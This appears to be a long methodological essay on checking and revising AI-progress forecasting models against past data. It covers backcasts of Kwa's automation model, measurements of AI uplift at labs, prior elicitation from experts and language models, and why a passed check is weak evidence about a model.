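Constant past growth was a simplification, and the first equation mostly disagrees with it. Setting S to 1 in January 2026 and writing R for the combined contribution of labour and compute, the equation becomes

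$$S(t)^{\beta} = 1 - \beta \int_t^{0} R(u)\, du$$

with t in years and R(0) = ln 5. Take the middle values (α = 0.21, ζ = 0.69, β = 0.65) and let staff and compute grow before 2026 at the rates Kwa gives for the years just after. The right-hand side then reaches zero two years back. According to this draw, AI software had no efficiency at all at the start of 2024, when GPT-4 was already on sale.

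The backcast goes wrong when β is high because a high β makes each improvement harder than the last. Earlier improvements were therefore easier, and the implied rate of progress grows without limit further back in time. With the other inputs in the middle of their ranges, this happens whenever β is above about 0.53, as it is in roughly four draws in five.

High values of β could be the cause. Dropping them would bring the forecast forward, since Kwa finds that a β of 0.9 delays 99 percent automation to 2034. The cause could equally be the 5-fold annual growth rate. At 3-fold a year the middle draw never reaches zero, and adopting that rate would push the forecast back. The middle draw also never reaches zero if compute grew 4-fold a year before 2026. In that case the inputs are fine and only the assumed history needs to change. So a backtest of this model is feasible, and it would start with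 the company's past compute and staff, which someone could look up or estimate.

### What measurements of uplift measure

Kwa suggests estimating f from randomised trials and by asking AI company employees about their uplift. Both kinds of evidence are available for 2025, although neither measures f.

METR (2026) describes two such trials with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. For that spring, the five combinations in the backcast give speed-ups between 1.09 and 1.63. No draw can produce a slowdown like the one in the trial, because the model is built on the assumption that people use AI only where it saves time. The developers were also working on projects they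 knew well, where AI would help least, and their tasks were not AI research.

In the follow-up, which began in August 2025, AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for ten developers from the first trial and by 4 percent for 47 new ones. These are speed-ups of 1.22 and 1.04, and both confidence intervals include zero effect. If the speed-up is 1/(1 − f), f is 0.18 and 0.04, below Kwa's entire range for January 2026. But METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to give up AI for half of their work, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

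Estimates based on what people produce, by contrast, overstate how much time AI saved. They use the time needed to reproduce that output by hand, but Epoch AI points out that engineers without AI would have built less, or something else.

Self-reported speed-ups are higher still. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) said that AI had raised the value of their work 2-fold in March 2026 and, in retrospect, 1.3-fold in March 2025. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in the first trial had felt faster while working more slowly. Anthropic's staff reported a median 4-fold increase in output in March 2026. METR (2026) had judged an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be weak evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

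Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the speed-up from AI should be measured by how large an increase in working speed people would accept in exchange for giving up AI. For engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic, Greenblatt's estimate was about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times by April. Greenblatt thinks most people wrongly consider how much longer their current work would take without AI. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt writes that this work might take 3 to 20 times longer, partly because people have shifted to work that suits AI.

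In July, Kwa (2026) estimated uplift from the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half of their time coding, and code and other work combine in a Cobb–Douglas function (a product of powers, here square roots), their total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This estimate barely depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If it substitutes badly, the 8-fold rise means that coding became enormously faster and freed time for everything else, whereas if it substitutes well, people moved into coding and each hour became only moderately more productive. Kwa settled on about 2.5 because AI speeds up low-stakes code the most.

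Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, was not convinced. He argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of only 1.6 by the same formula.

Greenblatt's and Kwa's figures are for *serial* uplift, meaning that every researcher works that much faster. The 1/(1 − f) in the model is *parallel* uplift, which is equivalent to having more researchers. Doubling researchers' speed increases output more than doubling their number. Kwa cites Greenblatt's suggestion that research progress rises with serial uplift to the power 0.55, while the middle exponent on parallel labour in the February model is 0.21. With these exponents, a serial uplift of 2.8 would be equivalent to having 15 times as many researchers, and f would be 0.93. Treating 2.8 as parallel uplift would instead give an f of 0.65.

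The doubtful corner of the backcast gives a speed-up of 1.54 for January 2025. By the same conversion, this corresponds to a serial uplift of only 1.18, which is easier to believe, but the automation fraction of 35 percent of tasks at that date is still hard to believe.

These estimates may say more about v than about f. If k is the factor by which the speed-up minus one grows in a year, then 1/v = ln 13/ln k, and a respondent who always exaggerates in the same proportion would leave k unchanged:

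| Estimate of uplift | From | To | Implied 1/v |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.3 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Greenblatt, January to April 2026 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Kwa's formula applied to Anthropic's code, late 2025 to mid-2026 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| METR's survey, forecast for March 2027 | 2 | 2.5 | 6.3 |

The first three rows fall in the fast half of Kwa's range or beyond it, so, like the backcast, they cast doubt on the slow values. They would be weaker evidence if effective compute grew more than 13-fold a year in this period, or if new models led people to write more code than they needed. The last row is a forecast, and it implies automation much slower than anything in Kwa's range, so the forecasters apparently expected the curve to flatten even though they remembered its steepest part.

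### The company reports of late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much more information. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers writing code faster and running more experiments, but cautions that overall progress probably won't speed up as much because research has many other bottlenecks. A second instalment followed in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) draws on it to report that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

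The 46 percent is a success rate on tasks of one length that researchers chose to give to an agent, so it does not measure f. The denominator of f also includes work that nobody would give to an agent. The rate varies by type of work, from 79 percent for checking on training runs to 25 percent for complex code that runs finished models. In Kwa's model, tasks that AI can't do limit the overall speed-up, so an average over types of work can hide the tasks that set the limit.

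METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, which is further from f, and put it at about twice the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't retrace how METR reached the estimate.

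Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up of progress due to AI. Their model, with inputs from less than three months earlier, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent, even under the most aggressive forecaster's settings.

Kwa's February inputs also give a speed-up below METR's figure of 1.7. With constant growth, f in the middle draw is 0.56 in November 2026, which multiplies effective labour by 2.3. Raising 2.3 to the power 0.21 gives a speed-up in software research of 1.19. With the same exponent, a speed-up of 1.7 requires f to be 0.92. Only draws that combine a high f, fast automation and a high labour share come close to 1.7, and their speed-up applies only to software, while METR's figure is for progress as a whole.

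This check covers months that Kwa could not have seen, and the model's inputs look too slow, as they did in the backcast. The labour exponent is as likely to be the cause as the automation fraction. In April, Greenblatt had estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2, close to Kwa's middle draw, so if this was a misjudgment, it was not unique to a simple model. One company's record on tasks with clear answers is also weak evidence about AI research in general.

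The choice of baseline matters too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. In Kwa's middle draw, AI was already adding 24 percent to effective labour partway through that period, so a comparison with it would slightly understate AI's effect. Anthropic's safety policy uses a baseline less affected by AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy's threshold is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much.

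### Unlimited labour and unlimited compute

Some parts of a model concern conditions that have never existed, so a forecaster cannot test them against the historical record. But the forecaster can set an input to an absurdly high value and ask whether the result is believable, much as Good did with imaginary experiments.

The usual formula for combining labour and compute has the same form as GATE's formula for combining tasks, including the parameter ρ. If both have a weight of one half and ρ is negative, output is

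$$Y = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho} + \tfrac12 C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

As L grows without limit, its term vanishes. Starting from L = C = 1, output can therefore rise by a factor of at most 2^(1/|ρ|). When ρ is 0, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas, as in Kwa's model, and there is no limit. The weights matter as much as ρ does. The last two columns give labour a weight of 0.235, the middle of Kwa's range for its share:

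| ρ | Unlimited labour, equal weights | Unlimited labour, weight 0.235 | Unlimited compute, labour weight 0.235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 37 |
| −0.15 | 102 | 6.0 | about 16,000 |
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The AI Futures Model uses a median of −0.15. Kwa asked Lifland why it didn't use Cobb–Douglas, since 0 is within the plausible range. As Kwa recalls, Lifland answered that a fixed number of researchers with infinite compute would then make infinitely fast progress, which is implausible.

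Kwa doesn't find it so implausible. With infinite compute, researchers might build superintelligence in days or weeks, a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times. After that, they might take months to develop algorithms that would take people billions of years with today's compute. Kwa adds that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period of the forecast, so the behaviour at infinite compute hardly matters.

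The second reply is the stronger one. At 99 percent automation, effective labour is 100 times the staff. With a labour weight of 0.235, constant returns and fixed compute, that multiplies research output by 3.0 under Cobb–Douglas and by 2.3 with ρ at −0.15. The two formulas give completely different results in the infinite limit, but only modestly different ones for the 2030s. The objection also applies in part to Lifland's choice, because a 16,000-fold speed-up from compute alone would strike most people as almost as strange as an infinite one.

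One extreme assumption can be checked against past data. Kwa's February model assumes, to be conservative, that researchers cannot substitute one research task for another. Suppose that coding used to take half of researchers' time, that AI speeds up only coding, and that code and other work must always rise in proportion. Then even infinitely fast coding could at most double the amount of code, because the other work would take up all of the time. Anthropic's 8-fold increase is well above that limit, and the 2.5-fold increase that remains after Rush's discounts is also above it. Either AI was also speeding up the other work, or researchers were shifting towards the tasks that AI had sped up. In the second case, 1/(1 − f) understates how much a given level of automation helps, and replacing the assumption would make the forecast earlier.

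## How to revise inputs after a failed check

A failed check can have several remedies, which lead to different forecasts. Before choosing one, the forecaster should rule out mistakes in the check itself, such as the missing balloon bursts or a time horizon on the wrong scale.

### Choosing a remedy

The forecaster should correct an input when independent evidence supports a better value, as measurements of neural networks did for Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress. If the forecaster has no better central value but claimed too much precision, they should widen the input's distribution.

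Correcting the median and widening the interval can fix the same failed check but lead to different forecasts. In the earlier distribution for compute growth, which had a median of 3, a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6 and a new rate drawn each year, only 0.1 percent of draws reached the record of 4.5. Raising the median to 3.6 increases that share to 5 percent, as does keeping the median at 3 and widening the interval to 0.8–11. But widening the interval also gives a 5 percent chance that compute grows less than a thousandfold over the next decade, which raising the median practically rules out.

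If each input passes on its own but the combinations fail, the inputs need correlation. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes asking the expert for the probability p that both quantities in a pair fall above their medians or both fall below. If correlated normal variables link the two, p corresponds to a correlation of sin(π(p − ½)). If an expert answers 70 percent for every pair among spending, price-performance and run length, the implied correlations are 0.59. With the earlier distributions for these factors, the interval for yearly compute growth then widens from 1.7–5.2 to 1.4–6.4, and the share of draws that reach 4.5 rises from 11 to 19 percent. O'Hagan warns that with three or more quantities, the answers may imply correlations that cannot all hold at once.

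If no believable inputs reproduce the historical record, the equation needs to change. This was the case with the AI 2027 uplift formula, which was fixed by adding AI's contribution to the human one. Any new mechanism needs its own evidence, as do the optional mechanisms in GATE.

If a fault does little harm within some range of dates, the forecaster can sometimes restrict the claim to that range. In the middle draw of Kwa's model, AI software has zero efficiency two years before the start, but the same equation gives a smooth curve going forward. The headline forecast must also stay within the range, so a forecaster who trusts a model only until 2030 can report the chance of AGI by 2030, but not a median date of 2034.

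### Discarding draws

The last option is to delete every draw that contradicts the record. Suppose training compute grows by a factor that is the product of spending growth (2, 3 or 4) and growth from everything else (1, 1.5 or 2). All nine combinations are equally likely, and the rates stay constant:

| | Everything else: 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending: 2 | 2 | 3 | **4** |
| Spending: 3 | 3 | **4.5** | 6 |
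| Spending: 4 | **4** | 6 | 8 |

If compute actually grew 4.5-fold a year and the forecaster accepts draws between 3.5 and 5.5, only the three draws in bold remain. Compute must grow about 5.5-fold a year to increase 5,000-fold in five years. Three of the nine original draws are at least that fast, but none of the remaining draws is, so the forecast probability of a 5,000-fold increase falls from 33 percent to zero.

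Discarding draws that fall outside the tolerance is a crude form of fitting. It applies Bayes' rule with a likelihood of 1 inside the tolerance and 0 outside. The check is then part of building the model, so the forecaster can't also test the model against the same record. A less crude version weights each draw by how well it fits the record. If the measured growth rate has a normal error of 0.2 on a natural-log scale, this weighting gives 5,000-fold growth a probability of 20 percent instead of zero.

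The surviving sets of inputs also have a correlation that nobody entered, because fast spending growth now always goes with slow growth in everything else. The forecaster has to keep each set together, since redrawing the inputs separately would bring back all nine combinations. *Generative Bayesian Modeling with Implicit Priors* likewise recommends keeping the draws themselves, because fitting a standard distribution to them can introduce severe bias. In its example, predictions from the original prior were wrong by up to five orders of magnitude, and conditioning on just five observations reduced the error to two orders of magnitude.

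Discarding draws works best when the record lies well inside the simulated range, so the forecaster should report how many draws remain. With Kwa's inputs, a ceiling of 1.1 on the speed-up for January 2025 left only 0.5 percent of draws, or 50 in 10,000. So low a share suggests that an input or an equation needs correcting, and discarding draws would hide the problem.

### Asking experts about observables

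A forecaster who needs a new input distribution can ask an expert for one directly, but the expert may not know which values of the input are plausible. In *predictive elicitation*, the expert instead gives probabilities for something observable, and the forecaster infers the input distribution from them. *Adaptive Forecasting Models Based on Predictive Distributions* (Winkler, Smith and Kulkarni, 1978) used this approach to forecast how long asphalt pavements last before they crack from fatigue.

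Kadane and co-authors developed a well-known version in 1980 for linear models, in which an outcome is a weighted sum of several factors plus random error. *An Elicitation Method for Multiple Linear Regression Models* (Garthwaite and Dickey, 1990) explains how it works. The expert names a median outcome for each of several settings of the factors. The expert then splits the range above the median into two equally likely parts, and splits the top part the same way twice more, which gives the 75th, 87.5th and roughly 94th percentiles. The medians determine the expected weights, and the higher percentiles help determine the spread.

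Next, the expert imagines a few particular outcomes, then more in stages, and revises the median and upper quartile at each setting as the outcomes are added. If a surprising outcome at one setting changes the expert's estimates at another, the expert's uncertainty about the two settings is correlated.

People judge the tails of a distribution poorly, and they revise their opinions too little when given imaginary data. Garthwaite and Dickey therefore dropped the two highest percentiles and kept only one imaginary observation. *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (2023) adds that the original method needs many answers.

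Structured elicitation adds a feedback step. In SHELF, the protocol O'Hagan uses, experts first write down a range outside which the true value would be very surprising, then a median and quartiles. They then discuss their answers and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe. Software fits a curve to the agreed judgments, and the facilitator points out what the curve implies.

In a 2014 workshop for the UK Department of Health, five experts estimated how much the rate of long-term illness among people over 85 would change by 2035. They rejected the first probability curve because it was symmetric, unlike their beliefs. The second curve ruled out any fall of more than 2 percent. They knew this was not strictly realistic but accepted it as close enough.

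O'Hagan prefers quartiles to 95 percent limits because people don't distinguish well between high levels of confidence. When participants in one of his courses gave an upper limit for the length of a taxi journey, their first answer averaged about 90 minutes, whether they were asked for a limit they were 95 percent sure of or "almost sure" of.

### A small test with human heights

Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020) generalized predictive elicitation in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*. The expert divides the possible outcomes into ranges and gives each a probability. A computer then searches for the input distributions whose simulated outcomes best match those probabilities. The parameter α measures how well the model can reproduce the expert's answers. A low α may mean that the model's equations can't represent the expert's beliefs.

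Five doctoral students in computer science tried the method on a model of how boys grow. They gave percentiles for height at birth and at ages 2.5, 10 and 17.5. They also gave distributions for the model's parameters directly. The table compares the average values in the resulting priors with a published fit to real data, in centimetres:

| Student | Adult height, from heights | Adult height, asked directly | Height at growth spurt, from heights | Height at growth spurt, asked directly |
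|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174.5 | 176.2 | 162.8 | 129.1 |
| 2 | 191.7 | 172.7 | 153.7 | 129.1 |
| 3 | 177.1 | 174.6 | 148.8 | 78.5 |
| 4 | 174.5 | 50.5 | 162.8 | 129.1 |
| 5 | 174.4 | 159.7 | 162.6 | 121.8 |
| Published fit | 174.6 | 174.6 | 162.9 | 162.9 |

For all five students, asking about heights gave a better value for the growth spurt than asking directly about the model's parameters. For adult height, which is easy to picture, asking directly gave a better value for two students. α was between 6.9 and 17.1 when the students answered about heights and between 1.2 and 1.5 when they answered about parameters. All five were more comfortable with the questions about heights.

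This is weak evidence, partly because there were only five students. The search selects priors to fit the answers about heights, so we should expect a higher α. Three students' priors match both published heights to within 0.3 cm, which is suspiciously close for rough guesses. The search may have started near those values. The test also measured how well the priors describe known facts, not whether they improve forecasts.

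Newer software takes the same approach. *Translating predictive distributions into informative priors* (2023) fits a curve to a few percentiles of an observable, then looks for a prior that reproduces the curve. *elicito* (2025), a Python package, adjusts the input distributions until simulated percentiles match the expert's. In one example, it sets seven numbers from three percentiles for each of four quantities. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues found in *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) that few modellers use such methods, partly because the tools don't work with the software they build models in.

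### Asking a language model

A forecaster without access to experts might ask a language model. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) prompts the model for several sets of priors, with a justification and a confidence level for each. Candidate priors are easy to get this way, but their stated uncertainty is unreliable. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about health, personality and job statistics, and the models' 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time. Human experts are overconfident too, but O'Hagan puts the same figure for people at perhaps 65 percent in the worst studies.

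Asking for a higher confidence level doesn't solve the problem. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) finds that coverage often levels off as the stated confidence rises. Hobor and colleagues had more success with recalibration, which widens the intervals according to the model's errors on questions with known answers. A forecaster could do the same with past questions about AI, if there are enough whose answers the model hasn't already seen.

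Asking a language model for the same prior many times doesn't help much. *LLM-Prior* (2025) proposes multiplying several priors together, which makes the result narrower with each prior added. This is right only if the priors' errors are independent. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, found correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the errors of different answers, even when the answers came from different companies' models. At a correlation of 0.95, averaging 20 answers reduces the typical error by about 2 percent, but a formula that assumes independence makes the range 4.5 times narrower.

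Much of the shared error arose because the models gave each factor's total association with the outcome instead of its effect with the other factors held fixed. A forecaster who asks for the rate of algorithmic progress could similarly get a rate that includes growth in compute. On 18 additional problems, the language model's central values improved predictions on six and worsened them on four.

### An example with training compute

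Suppose a forecaster needs a distribution for the yearly growth of the largest training run and starts from the earlier rough figure of 6 × 10²⁶ operations for 2026. That figure was itself extrapolated from past growth, so a real elicitation should start from a measured run.

A hypothetical expert gives a median of 6 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest run three years from now, with quartiles of 3 × 10²⁷ and 1.2 × 10²⁸. The median is ten times today's largest run, which implies growth of 2.15-fold a year. Each quartile differs from the median by a factor of 2. If the natural logarithm of three-year growth is normally distributed, its quartiles lie 0.674 standard deviations from its median, so its standard deviation is ln(2)/0.674, or 1.03.

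These answers don't show whether the expert is unsure about the underlying growth rate or about year-to-year variation. To separate the two, the forecaster can ask about an imaginary observation, as in the method of Kadane and co-authors: "If the largest run grew 4-fold in the first year, what growth would you expect in the second?"

| Expected growth in second year | Uncertainty about yearly growth | 90% interval for one year's growth | 90% interval for ten years' growth |
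|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | all lasting | 1.2 to 3.8 | 8 to 600,000 |
| 2.9 | half lasting | 1.1 to 4.3 | 13 to 360,000 |
| 2.15 | all temporary | 0.8 to 5.7 | 100 to 47,000 |

All three rows match the expert's answers for 2029. People revise too little in response to imaginary data, so the expert's answer probably understates the lasting part, which would make the ten-year range too narrow.

The forecaster then shows the expert what the inputs imply about past training runs. In the median draw, the largest run of 2020 used 6 × 10²⁴ operations, 20 times as many as GPT-3, and the largest run of 2016 already used about as many as GPT-3, four years before GPT-3 appeared. If all the uncertainty is about a lasting growth rate, only 7 percent of draws put the largest 2020 run at or below GPT-3's compute.

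The expert may realise that multiplying today's run by ten was just a convenient guess, and raise the median to 1.5 × 10²⁸, which implies 2.9-fold growth a year. In the median draw, the 2020 run is then about three times the size of GPT-3's, and 29 percent of draws put it at or below GPT-3's size.

The expert may instead stand by the first answer because the supply of AI chips has recently grown only 2.5-fold a year. That is a good reason to expect a slowdown, but it is not evidence about growth before 2026. In that case, the model should use the recorded rate for the past and the expert's distribution for the future.

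The forecaster should show the expert past data only after the expert has answered, and should keep the answers from before and after. O'Hagan asked course participants for the probability that a number was above 2 million and the probability that it was above 8 million. Those who saw the larger figure first gave higher probabilities on average for both, and a chart of past growth could influence an expert in the same way.

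### Adjusting until the date looks right

A forecaster who sees a new arrival date after every revision can keep revising until the date looks right. With Cotra's growth rates after 2025, for example, effective compute takes about 31 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. If a check leads the forecaster to raise algorithmic progress to 3-fold a year, the time falls to 16 years. If that seems too short, the forecaster can raise the distance to fifteen orders of magnitude and lower compute growth from 1.9-fold to 1.6-fold a year, which lengthens the time to 22 years. Each change would look like a reasonable judgment, and no historical data can test the distance.

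People tend to search harder for mistakes after a result they dislike. The simplest protection is to hide the forecast date and look only at past observables until the revision is final. The forecaster can also ask whether the same evidence would have led to the same change if that change had moved the date the other way.

A surprising date is still a good reason to look for a mistake. But if the forecaster finds none and changes the inputs anyway, the model's date only reflects what the forecaster already believed. It is better to publish the model's date and the forecaster's own date separately, as Lifland did for the automated coder.

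### A record of changes

Revision is a normal part of modelling. Gelman and colleagues expect an analyst to go through a series of models, some of them spoiled by bad priors or programming errors. Readers of a forecast usually see only the last one, so the forecaster should publish a record of what failed, what changed and how the forecast moved. For the invented expert above, it could look like this:

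| Version | What failed | What changed and why | Median wait for a run 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | First answers | 9.0 years |
| 2 | Median draw for 2020 was 20 times GPT-3's compute | Median for 2029 raised to 1.5 × 10²⁸; the expert had guessed a round multiple | 6.4 years |
| 3 | By 2036, the largest run needed almost five times its present share of the world's chips | Growth after 2029 limited to 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth in chip supply | 7.0 years |

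The record should also list changes the forecaster considered and rejected, the share of draws discarded, and whether the forecaster could see the date when deciding. Recording the reasons is as important as recording the numbers. In the UK health workshop, the experts agreed on a 20 percent chance that the illness rate would rise by more than 4 percent, although only one of them had individually put the chance below 25 percent. They had reasons for the lower figure, but O'Hagan admits that the written record left them out, so a reader would rightly wonder whether the figure was defensible.

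The forecaster should make changes one at a time and keep them in order, because the effect of each change can depend on the ones before it. In the table, the limit on growth adds 0.6 years, but it would have added nothing if introduced first, because the median growth rate was then only 2.15-fold a year.

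## What a passed check does and does not show

After enough revisions, almost any model will pass a prior predictive check. The argument for then putting more trust in its forecast has three premises:

1. The past tests the mechanism. A model with the wrong equations would probably have failed to reproduce the record.
2. The mechanism continues. Whatever drove progress in the past will keep driving it until the forecast date.
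3. The forecaster did not choose the inputs to fit, and would have entered the same values without seeing the record.

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass is worth. If a "good" model is one whose forecasts are reliable and a "bad" model is any other, then

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{\Pr(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{good})}{\Pr(\text{bad})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}$$

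If bad models pass as often as good ones, the last fraction is 1 and a pass is no evidence that a model is good. Gelman and Shalizi (2011) make the same point in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, where they argue that passing a test makes a model more credible only if the test is *severe*. The term comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo and means that the test would probably have caught an error if there were one. They add that even a model that passes every possible check is open to criticism, because modern models contain many quantities that nobody can observe.

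### Two curves with the same past

In the critique of AI 2027, titotal fitted two curves to METR's 80 percent time horizons. One was the superexponential curve from the AI 2027 model, with its inputs set by the data instead of by the forecasters. The horizon starts at 9.5 minutes in early 2025, the first doubling takes 4.6 months, and each later doubling takes 8.4 percent less time than the one before. In the other curve, the number of doublings per year rises steadily:

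$$H(t) = 9.5\ \text{min} \times 2^{\,0.1t^2 + 2.17t}$$

Here t is in years. The horizon initially doubles 2.17 times a year, and this rate rises by 0.2 every year. Each curve has three adjustable numbers, and titotal found the difference in fit negligible. Both fit METR's data better than the curves the AI 2027 model used.

The fitted values give these horizons, counting 2,000 working hours a year:

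| Years from the start | Shrinking doublings | Steadily rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| −4.75 (GPT-3) | 2.1 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| −3 | 11 seconds | 12 seconds |
| −1 | 2.0 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 2 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | 4 months | 27 hours |
| 4 | 800 years | 5 weeks |
| 4.75 (about 2030) | infinite | 6 months |

Between 2019 and the start, the two curves never differ by more than 15 percent. The tolerance suggested earlier was a factor of 7, so no backcast could pass one and fail the other. New data separate them slowly, because the curves are only a factor of about 2.5 apart in December 2026 and don't reach a factor of 7 until late 2027.

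Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that, if growth is superexponential, they found the steadily rising rate less plausible than shrinking doubling times. They may be right, but that is a judgment about how AI progress works, and the fit to past data does not support it.

titotal then drew six curves, each with a story about which data points to trust. The dates they give for a superhuman coder range from less than a year away to about ten years away, and in one curve, which levels off at a horizon of 10 hours, it never arrives. titotal endorsed none of them.

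Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that agreement with data can never verify a model of a natural system. If someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper," finding them at home doesn't prove that it is raining, because they could have stayed in for another reason. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is the same fallacy, called affirming the consequent. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel out, as the uplift formula and the short doubling time did in the AI 2027 backcast.

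Taken strictly, this argument counts against every scientific theory, so it can't show that a pass is worthless. Oreskes and colleagues accept that a match can *confirm* a model to some degree, and that more numerous and more varied observations confirm it more strongly. AI forecasters can more easily find varied observations than numerous ones. The record of time horizons is short, but a model that also reproduces past compute, spending and uplift has passed checks that many wrong models would have failed.

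### Causes that have not acted yet

Even a model that explains the past correctly can be wrong about the future if something new takes over. Suppose AI research would progress at a rate of 1 without help from AI, that AI currently adds 0.1 to the rate, and that this addition grows 5-fold a year. Over the whole of the past, AI has then contributed

$$\frac{0.1}{\ln 5} = 0.06\ \text{years}$$

of progress, or about three weeks. Over the next three years it contributes 0.1 × (5³ − 1)/ln 5, or 7.7 years. A model with this feedback and a model without it would give almost the same backcast. Both would pass, though one expects 3 years of progress by the end of the period and the other nearly 11. Kwa's doubt that anyone could backtest a model of automated research comes from the same difficulty.

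If a record ends before companies reach the longest training run worth paying for, or before they run short of chips, it also contains no sign of the slowdown that would follow.

Oreskes and colleagues cite evidence from *post-audits*, in which hydrologists compare an old groundwater model's forecasts with what happened. Models that had matched past data well often forecast very poorly, either because the modeller had misunderstood the system or because the system later changed. In a review of five post-audits, none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Modellers had calibrated several of them on records too short to show the range of natural conditions.

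### A test on a century of economic growth

Climate economics is a closer parallel because its models also run for decades on inputs that are partly based on judgment. DICE, which William Nordhaus first published in 1992, combines a simple climate model with a model of economic growth. Governments use models of this kind to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. The growth assumptions strongly affect the estimate. With typical settings, $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $5 today if consumption grows 1 percent a year, but only about 70 cents if it grows 2 percent.

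Millner and McDermott (2016), in *Model confirmation in climate economics*, tested the growth part of DICE on US data from 1870 to 2010. In DICE, growth comes mostly from productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields. Productivity growth starts at one rate and slowly declines towards a lower one. They estimated the starting rate and the speed of decline from one period, then used the model to forecast the following decades. They made the test easier by giving the model the true size of the labour force throughout.

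Millner and McDermott first trained the model on data from 1870–1920. It fitted those fifty years well, but its forecast fell far short of actual productivity in the second half of the twentieth century. Its forecast of output fell even further short, because lower predicted productivity also meant less predicted investment. The data up to 1920 gave no sign of the surge in productivity after the Second World War. Millner and McDermott note that economists in 1920 would have found the forecast perfectly plausible.

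They then repeated the exercise from every possible starting year. With 30 years of training data and a 30-year forecast, actual growth fell outside the forecast range in most years. With 50-year periods, the model did badly before the war and well after it. A test on only the last 60 years of data would therefore have made the model look better than it was.

These results are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem, because the windows overlap heavily and the forecasts from 1900 onward cover fewer than four separate 30-year periods. The forecast ranges also reflect only uncertainty about the two productivity inputs, not recessions and other shocks, so actual growth should fall outside them fairly often. But wider ranges would not have fixed the main problem, which was that neither fifty years of data nor a good fit indicated that the trend would change.

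METR's record covered only about six years when *AI 2027* came out, so a model that passes a check against it may have been tested on only one kind of growth.

Millner and McDermott also explain why the usual treatments of uncertainty can't replace such a test. Sensitivity analysis, probability distributions over the inputs and interviews with experts all explore what a model can produce if its equations are right. Only a comparison with outcomes tests the equations. Some rival climate models take economic growth from outside scenarios, so nobody can test that part of them. Millner and McDermott consider it a virtue of DICE that it could fail such a test.

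### Inputs chosen with the record in view

If a forecaster knows that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year and sets the median of the input distribution to 4.4, half of the draws will lie above the observed rate. The same would be true if compute had grown 2-fold or 10-fold, because the forecaster would have used that figure as the median instead. The check could not have failed, so passing it provides no evidence about the model.

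Choosing inputs to fit makes a pass much weaker evidence but barely affects a failure. These pass rates are invented:

| | Good models that pass | Bad models that pass | A pass multiplies the odds of a good model by | A failure divides them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs chosen without the record | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 12 |
| Inputs chosen to fit the record | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 10 |

A model probably has a serious fault if it fails to match data that its forecasters already knew when they chose the inputs. The AI 2027 forecasters knew METR's record well at that stage, but the backcast still exposed the error in the uplift formula.

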